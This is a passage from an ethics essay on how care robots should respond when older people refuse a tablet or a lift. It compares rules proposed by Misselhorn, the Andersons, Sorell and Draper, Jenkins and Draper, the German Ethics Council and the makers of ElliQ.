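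This makes it less clear what the avatar would decide. Misselhorn says that it acts where the user can't and doesn't take over moral decisions she would otherwise make. Reminding her of a tablet she is about to forget fits that description. A woman who has just said no has already decided, so the robot only has to settle what happens afterwards. If she can also cancel the email, the avatar is close to a set of defaults she can veto. That is a modest role, but better than EthEl's five entries, none of which came from the user.

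The veto is a problem for Cora, who asked her nurse to keep trying whenever she panicked. Misselhorn says in one place that the user may override decisions that don't match her value profile, and in another that she may correct the robot at any time. If Cora can always send it away, her earlier request has no effect when she panics, which is the only time it was meant for. If her panicked "no" counts only when it fits her profile, the robot has to judge which of her refusals are really hers.

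Care ethics plays little part in building the avatar, and Misselhorn defends autonomy against care ethics. She calls Coeckelbergh's criticism of people attached to their independence patronising, because it does not take their wish for self-determination seriously as a moral claim. This is a good reply to Coeckelbergh but a weaker one to Li, whose interviewees cared more about their relationships. An avatar could record those too, for example as "ask my daughter before anyone else". That would turn the relationship into a setting, though one the user chose.

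A care ethicist would still object that the profile leaves out the reason for the woman's refusal this morning. It records how much risk she tolerates, and it stays the same on a day when her throat hurts. Mol would add that she may not know how she ranks dizziness against danger until she has lived with both for a month. Constantly revising the profile partly allows for this, but the revision takes place between the woman and a machine, and Misselhorn herself warns that such robots must not leave people isolated.

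### Refusal and mild cognitive impairment

Misselhorn intends the avatar for people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives, and excludes those with cognitive impairment. The man in the lift could never have trained one. Many people's abilities lie somewhere between his and the woman's, and some people who start out like her will become cognitively impaired. Suppose the woman sets up her avatar at 75 and tells it that her health comes first. At 80, when her memory is getting worse, she starts refusing the tablet.

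Li gives designers some vocabulary for this, adapted from the bioethicist Bart Collopy, who split autonomy into pairs. Decisional autonomy is the ability to choose, and executional autonomy is the ability to carry out the choice. Direct autonomy means acting for oneself, and delegated autonomy means authorising somebody else to act. Other pairs contrast competent with incapacitated autonomy, authentic with inauthentic, and immediate with long-range. When the woman refuses at 80, she exercises immediate autonomy, while the profile holds a decision she delegated five years earlier. Collopy's pairs show that both the refusal and the earlier decision are hers, which a single autonomy score would hide, but they don't resolve the conflict.

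In the Bioethics Today post, Shaun Respess, Veljko Dubljević and colleagues describe work with people in this middle group. They say nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment. They trained Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot, for conversation and emotional support, and they want to give such robots ethical guidance functions. One candidate is the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which weighs a person's character, the quality of the action and its likely results. Deontic logic, the formal logic of duty and permission, would turn the model's judgement into a verdict that an action is obligatory, permissible or prohibited.

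This last step has an advantage over the Andersons' ranking, which is always meant to pick one best action, because a system of permissions can allow several actions at once. If the woman refuses a tablet, it might prohibit hiding the drug in food, permit both asking again at noon and dropping the matter, and let her choose between those two. This example is a reconstruction, since the researchers don't work through a refusal.

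In their own medication example, a robot must know when it is responsible to dispense a drug "even if a patient is not requesting it". Not asking for a tablet is different from declining one, but the two can be hard to tell apart in someone whose memory is slipping. Such a patient may say no because she believes she has already taken the tablet, as Ada did.

The Agent-Deed-Consequence model contains no specific care element. Its attention to character and intention brings it a little closer to care ethics than a harm score would, since a robot would have to consider what the person is trying to do. But the model, as described, requires a judgement of the situation and no change in the relationship.

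The care ethicists' concerns appear more clearly in what people told the researchers. In a pilot study, 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met Sava. They were most interested in its compatibility and the quality of the social interaction, and nearly all of them thought such a robot could be a valuable companion against loneliness. Many also worried that it would talk down to people. A sample of 20 is too small to show how common that worry is, and the study concerned conversation, not a decision about medication. The worry still applies to the declined tablet, because a robot could make a permissible decision to ask again and still speak to the person as if to a toddler.

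## Whether a robot should ever decide a refusal

"Deciding a refusal" can cover up to six separate decisions when the woman says no to the tablet or the man pushes the robot's arms away. Someone could reasonably let a robot make some of them and not others. The list below is a reconstruction from the cases in this dispute.

| Decision | The tablet | The lift | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
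| Stop | Put the cup down | Halt the arms or lower him | Yes, though halting is risky if he is already in the air |
| Accept | Drop the matter for today | Leave him in bed | Yes, until harm occurs |
| Ask again | Offer the tablet at noon | Come back in twenty minutes | Mostly, though repeated asking can wear a person down |
| Persuade | Explain the risk of a stroke | Say there will be tea afterwards | Partly, but a person who feels tricked may stay wary |
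| Notify someone | Email the doctor | Call a care assistant | No, because the doctor can't unlearn it |
| Proceed anyway | Hide the drug in her food | Carry on lifting | No |

The Andersons' programs use one rule for several decisions about a refusal. MedEthEx learned the rule for deciding when to try again to change a patient's mind, and EthEl also uses it to decide when to notify the overseer.

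Unlike the other five, stopping takes almost no understanding of the person to do well. The man may be in pain, frightened or making a considered choice, but in each case the robot should stop pulling at him, and somebody can work out the reason afterwards. A nurse can also stop without yet accepting the refusal, as when she puts the cup down and sits with the woman. Persuading and notifying take far more understanding, since the right words and the right person to tell depend on why the woman refused.

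### What a carer can hand to a machine

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe suggest sorting such decisions by asking what an activity is for. In a goal-directed activity, the main point is a result outside the activity, as when someone drives to the shops only to get there. In a practice-oriented activity, the main point is the activity itself. Friends who meet for a drink could swap their news by message and quench their thirst at home, but they would miss the point of meeting. Most activities mix the two, and people can describe the same behaviour in several ways. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example was a man moving a handle up and down, who may be pumping water, tapping out a rhythm or doing his job.

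They hold that carers may delegate at least the goal-directed part of a care activity, provided the robot doesn't also take over a role or responsibility that belongs to the practice-oriented part. Van Wynsberghe's imaginary wee-bot is an example. It drives to the patient's room and waits until a nurse confirms that she is there, then collects the urine from the toilet and brings it out to her. The nurse chooses whether to send it to the laboratory or have the robot analyse it, and she remains responsible for getting the result to the oncologist.

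The care ethics critique covers neither a declined tablet nor a patient who resists a lift, so extending it to refusals is an inference. Giving a tablet can be divided about as cleanly as the urine sample task. A robot can keep track of the time, pick out the right pill and carry it across the room. Asking the woman who declines it what is wrong and helping her think it over belong to the practice-oriented part. A robot that followed the wee-bot's pattern would put the cup down and refer the refusal to a person.

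Her refusal also changes the robot's task. Carers can hand over goal-directed work because somebody has already settled the goal. Until she refuses, the robot is working towards something that she and her doctor both want. Afterwards that goal is in question, and a robot that keeps pursuing it is doing more than transport. A machine ethicist could answer that she still wants to avoid a stroke, so the robot may look for another way to help her do that. But the nurse would talk with her mostly to find out which goals she still holds.

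Lifting is harder to divide between a robot and a carer. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe say that people can physically separate the parts of sample collection but can separate the parts of lifting only in thought. The same touch that moves the man also frightens or reassures him. The German Ethics Council, a national advisory body, is more hopeful in its opinion *Robotics for Good Care* (2020). It suggests that a lifting robot can take the weight while the carer concentrates on calming the person and explaining what is happening. Elsewhere in the opinion, though, it doubts that anyone can separate regular physical help from empathic attention except in theory. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless a carer stays in the room during the lift.

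The distinction supports letting people have a human hear their refusals if they want, but it doesn't show that a human must hear every refusal. A woman at home who regards taking her pill as a chore and the robot as a dispenser may want her "no" to be final, without a nurse calling to ask how she feels.

They conclude that people should settle whether to use a care robot "by balancing different value considerations", drawn from care ethics, virtue ethics, the capability approach and liberalism, but they don't give any of these a weight. The weighing therefore remains, but it moves from the robot, at the moment of refusal, to the people who design, buy and agree to live with it. This is better in at least one way, because the person receiving care can argue with those people before anything happens.

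Because replacing staff with machines saves money, they also expect care homes to use robots whatever residents prefer, unless politicians make sure that people who don't want a machine can get a person. This matters because the man may be refusing the robot and not the lift. In a representative German survey that the Council cites, three quarters of respondents approved of a technically mature robot reminding people to take their medication, but only half approved of one helping people to the toilet, which is where the man was going. If no one is available to lift him, his carers can recognise what he is refusing and still have no alternative to offer.

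The care ethics critique could support any of three rules. The first is that a robot may decide nothing about a refusal. The second is that it may stop, wait, offer again or fetch a person, but never override the refusal. The third is that it may decide within limits agreed between the person and those who care for her. The critics don't present these rules together, and each has problems in particular cases.

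### Robots that decide nothing

The strictest rule fits the view of critics who say that a machine cannot be held responsible for what it does. The German Ethics Council similarly holds that only persons act morally and bear responsibility. It adds that a robot able to choose its own goals would be undesirable even if engineers could build one, since it might choose goals that were immoral or dangerous to the people in its care. The strict rule also fits van Wynsberghe and Robbins's view that a machine in a moral situation need not have a moral role.

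A robot that always stops when someone refuses also follows a fixed rule, and it takes as little account of that person's reasons as the Andersons' thresholds did. Ada, who wrongly believed she had taken her tablet at breakfast, would go without it, though she only needed to check her pill box.

A defender can reply that engineers chose this rule and will answer for it, so the robot has decided nothing. But engineers also chose EthEl's rule, and the Andersons hold the designers responsible as well. If it is enough that people chose the rule, the strict rule permits EthEl. The two machines still differ, because a robot that always stops doesn't have to assess the refusal. It needs no information about how autonomous the person is or how much harm is at stake. This difference makes the strict rule easier to defend for stopping than for anything that happens next.

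The strict rule can cause harm at night. Suppose the only care assistant on a corridor is busy with another resident when the man needs the toilet. The robot starts to lift him, he pushes, and it lowers him and calls her. By the time she arrives forty minutes later, he is wet and upset. Someone who holds the strict rule will say that the home should never run the robot unless a person is free to come. That is a good staffing rule, but a home that can't meet it will probably leave him in bed without the robot, with the same result.

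For people who live alone, the strict rule would exclude most of what a care robot is for. The woman could still have a machine that fetches her tablet when she asks, but not one that brings it unasked and then has to respond to her answer, unless someone was always available to take over. Some people would gladly accept that limit, but others would have to move into a care home sooner, and a care ethicist who cares about particular people can't dismiss that as a side issue.

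### Robots that stop, wait, ask again or fetch someone

A milder rule lets the robot do whatever leaves the question open. This is close to what experienced carers do when they leave and come back, or call a colleague. It is also close to what people asked for in one Swiss nursing home, according to *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*

The researchers were designing a robot to remind residents about therapy sessions and walk them there. They recruited 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They interviewed people for 30 to 45 minutes about each of the robot's tasks, and asked them to pick from a set of cards the three values that mattered most for each task. They also ran two 90-minute focus groups, one mainly for staff and therapists and one for residents, who saw a real robot demonstrate parts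 of the job.

The groups discussed refusals of therapy, not medication. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage a reluctant resident before accepting a refusal. All the groups, including the staff, agreed that the resident should have the final say. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." Therapists also wanted the robot to tell them when someone refused so they could step in.

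There were only five residents, all from one home, so the fact that none of them mentioned encouragement is weak evidence that residents in general don't want it. Still, the people who asked for encouragement were not the ones who would receive it. Missing a therapy session is also usually less serious than missing a stroke tablet, and someone who would let a robot coax her along a corridor might not want it to coax her into taking a drug.

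A therapist in the Swiss study said that she and her colleagues always try at least twice to encourage a resident, and that the skill lies in telling whether the resident is still undecided or has made up her mind. She doubted that a robot could do this. Residents' reasons for refusing could also be surprising. When the researchers asked about the walk back after therapy, one resident preferred to go alone because she didn't want to burden the robot. A robot that took this as a wish for independence or a dislike of robots would have misread her.

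Asking again can also become a way of overriding someone. Suppose the robot offers the tablet every quarter of an hour from eight until noon, 17 times in all, and each offer has an independent one in ten chance of getting her to swallow it just to be left in peace. The probability that she gives in by noon is 1 − 0.9<sup>17</sup>, or about 83 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for two offers. The numbers are invented, but they show that a robot forbidden to force anyone could still overcome her refusal most of the time. So the milder rule needs a limit on the number of offers, and somebody has to choose it.

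A run of refusals causes the opposite problem. If the man resists having his wet clothes changed five evenings in a row, stopping is the right response each time, but the five stops together leave him in wet clothes until his skin breaks. The robot could count refusals and fetch someone after the second, but the assistant who comes will face the same resistance and the same choice. She may know a song that settles him, or she may end up changing him against his will. The milder rule still requires that decision, but leaves it to a person who can be gentle and has to explain herself afterwards.

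Five days of declined tablets mean something different if the woman has capacity. She may simply have stopped taking the drug, as many younger people do, and then there is no reason to call anyone.

The claim that a robot should never override a refusal is also too strong. Suppose the room fills with smoke and the robot is the only thing in reach that can carry the man out, but he pushes it away. A robot that always stops would leave him there, and a care ethicist probably wouldn't defend that. People could write an exception beforehand that lets the arms keep moving only when a smoke alarm is sounding. This works because an alarm is easy for a machine to detect and the harm is certain and close. Dehydration, an infected sore or a missed tablet would each need its own exception, and the robot would again have to estimate harm, as EthEl does.

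### When the robot tells someone

Fetching a person is usually the gentlest option on the list for the man, but it may be the one the woman minds most, because it overrides one of her wishes even though nobody touches her.

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, take her side more firmly than most writers on care robots. They were working on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a companion for frail older people who still had mental capacity, especially those living alone. Their framework ranks autonomy above independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They reason that a middle-aged adult can choose friends her family dislikes, take risks and live with her own mistakes, and that age without cognitive impairment is no reason to treat an older adult differently.

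One of their examples is close to the case of the declined tablet. A sensor that detects missed medication could alert a healthy older user instead of a remote carer, leaving her free to take the tablets or not. She should also be able to switch off a robot's prompts to use her walking frame, even if she ends up with bruises. If a tap is left running, the robot may cut off the water, but it should then ask her, not an outsider, what to do next. A tablet robot built this way would tell the woman that the dose was still in its cup and ask what she wanted done with it, without sending an email at eleven o'clock.

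They give autonomy priority except when respecting a choice would seriously threaten the person's life or physical wellbeing. They allow that a robot should sometimes report a fall even if the person doesn't want it to. But they insist that the threshold for major harm must be high, because otherwise a cautious safety regime would leave people little autonomy.

The stroke tablet is hard to fit with this. A stroke is major harm, but one missed dose is unlikely to cause it, and Sorell and Draper give no rule for small chances of major harm. If any such chance justified reporting, the robot could report almost every missed dose of heart medicine. Their comparison with younger adults suggests a narrow exception, since few people would want a machine in a forty-year-old's kitchen reporting her missed blood-pressure tablets. The fall is different because a man on the floor may be unable to get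 help, while the woman in her chair can phone for it.

They also say that a lifting robot should refuse to drop a man from a balcony at his request, because it normally couldn't tell whether the request was competent and autonomous. But it can't tell that about a refusal either. In both cases a robot that doesn't know can do less, by not dropping the man and not pressing a tablet on a woman who refuses it. Doing less is safer for the man, but it is worse for a woman whose memory is failing and who says no because she has lost track of the day, and their framework doesn't account for her.

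A care ethicist would have a different worry about the woman who does have capacity. Under this scheme, the robot protects her from interference, but no one learns that she has stopped wanting the tablet unless she brings it up, so no one comes to ask about the dizziness. Sorell and Draper partly anticipate this when they remark that an older person may be managing everything herself because she is alone.

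Older people were less hostile to reporting than the framework might suggest. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) drew on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. Some groups consisted of people aged 62 to 95, some of family and friends who gave care, and some of paid carers. All discussed the same invented cases, which the project wrote to bring the framework's values into conflict.

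In one case Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers, likes the robot's reminders about her antibiotics but resists its prompts to move and to raise her leg. She isn't honest with her nurse about how much she moves. Several older participants thought the robot should tell the nurse, and one said there was otherwise no point in having it. Others found this kind of monitoring "unethical" or compared it to Big Brother. Overall the groups of older people were the most open to the monitoring, which surprised the researchers. But the participants were judging for Marie, not themselves, and most of them came from panels already working with the project, so they may have been keener on robots than other people.

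One paid carer suggested that the nurse and Marie look at a printout together, which is better than either reporting or silence. It would be less invasive than a robot announcing that Marie had ignored it three times. The nurse gets the same information either way, but with the printout Marie is there to explain it.

In another case Louis, who is 75, falls regularly and doesn't let the robot alert his family. After one fall he couldn't get up for some time and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law had to look after him. Some participants in every type of group thought his carers' interests should count. Jenkins and Draper agree that an older person's interests should sometimes yield, particularly when they are trivial. Sorell and Draper had put the burden of proof on carers who wanted to know more or to veto a decision.

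If the woman has a stroke, her daughter will probably do much of the work that follows. That gives the daughter a good reason to talk to her mother about the tablet. It is a weaker reason for the daughter to receive a robot's reports, because she can start that conversation without them. The case for reports is stronger when the person can't remember or describe what happened.

### Limits that the person agrees beforehand

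Much of the trouble with reporting would go away if the woman had said in advance what the robot may report. Jenkins and Draper suggest that older people decide beforehand what happens to information about them, and that everyone reviews the arrangement periodically. Under their proposal, a person could decide, for example, that a carer may look at the information only when she is present. Robots could then make some decisions about refusals, because the person has told them how.

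A product already in people's homes works partly like this. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a talking companion meant for older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp and sits beside a touch screen. In 2026 Washington State began to pay for it through Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. ElliQ keeps track of medication and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

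*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of AI ethics and related documents of the company that makes ElliQ. If a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ asks the user and promotes the goal only if she agrees. If she chooses to connect ElliQ to her health professionals, they set some goals, such as medication instructions. The company promises to share data only with her explicit permission. Its developers had discussed whether a relative who pays for the device should have a claim on what it records, and as a result they gave the user control.

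If the daughter wanted ElliQ to mention the tablet every morning, her mother would have to agree first. It is less clear what should happen if the mother agrees and then, one Tuesday, says no. Under the code, ElliQ should always act in the user's best interest, and her wishes should govern its unprompted suggestions "when possible". The code doesn't specify how many times ElliQ may ask again or which principle takes priority if the two conflict. Robots of this kind run on large language models, so the reply to her "no" may well vary from day to day, and no one could predict it from a rule as they could with the Andersons' robot.

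The preprint, dated August 2026, is based on documents and contains no observations of what ElliQ does when somebody declines a tablet. Two of its seven authors work for the company, one as chief executive, and Berlinger and colleagues acknowledge this. Their account is good evidence of what the developers intended, but users' reports would be needed to show whether ElliQ behaves as intended.

Agreement has its own weaknesses. For example, a person may agree for fear of losing the robot's other help. Sorell and Draper see nothing wrong with taking back a publicly funded single-purpose device that someone isn't using properly, but they note that a person who lost a robot with many functions would lose all of them. The woman might accept reports to her doctor because the same robot carries her shopping and connects her to her sister. Her agreement would not be free in the sense that matters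 to a care ethicist.

Sorell and Draper point out that physiotherapists coax rehabilitation patients through uncomfortable exercises and sometimes come close to coercing them. In their view, whether a robot may do the same could depend on what the person agreed to when it arrived. A physiotherapist can notice that today's wince is different from yesterday's and stop. A robot might lack that attentiveness even if it had the patient's permission.

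Jenkins and Draper conclude, much as Pontier and colleagues did, that carers may limit a person's autonomy for a short time to protect it over the longer term. This is reasonable for Marie, who could lose the use of her legs because of her ulcers. But a stroke could destroy the ability of the woman who refuses her tablet to decide anything, so the same argument could justify overriding almost any refusal of the tablet. To leave her a real right to refuse, the argument needs a limit, and an agreement she made while well is probably the best one available.

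The man with dementia can't make such an agreement now, and may never have thought about robots when he could. When a person cannot consent, the German Ethics Council recommends that relatives, nursing staff and doctors pool what they know and estimate the person's wellbeing according to their presumed wishes. It also warns that being moved by a robot without consent can be humiliating, because a person may feel handled like an object. The man's family might remember that he hated strangers touching him, and that he used to calm down when someone talked about his garden. They and the staff could then agree that the robot will never lift him unless somebody he knows is beside the bed. This rule leaves the robot little to decide, apart from stopping when he pushes.
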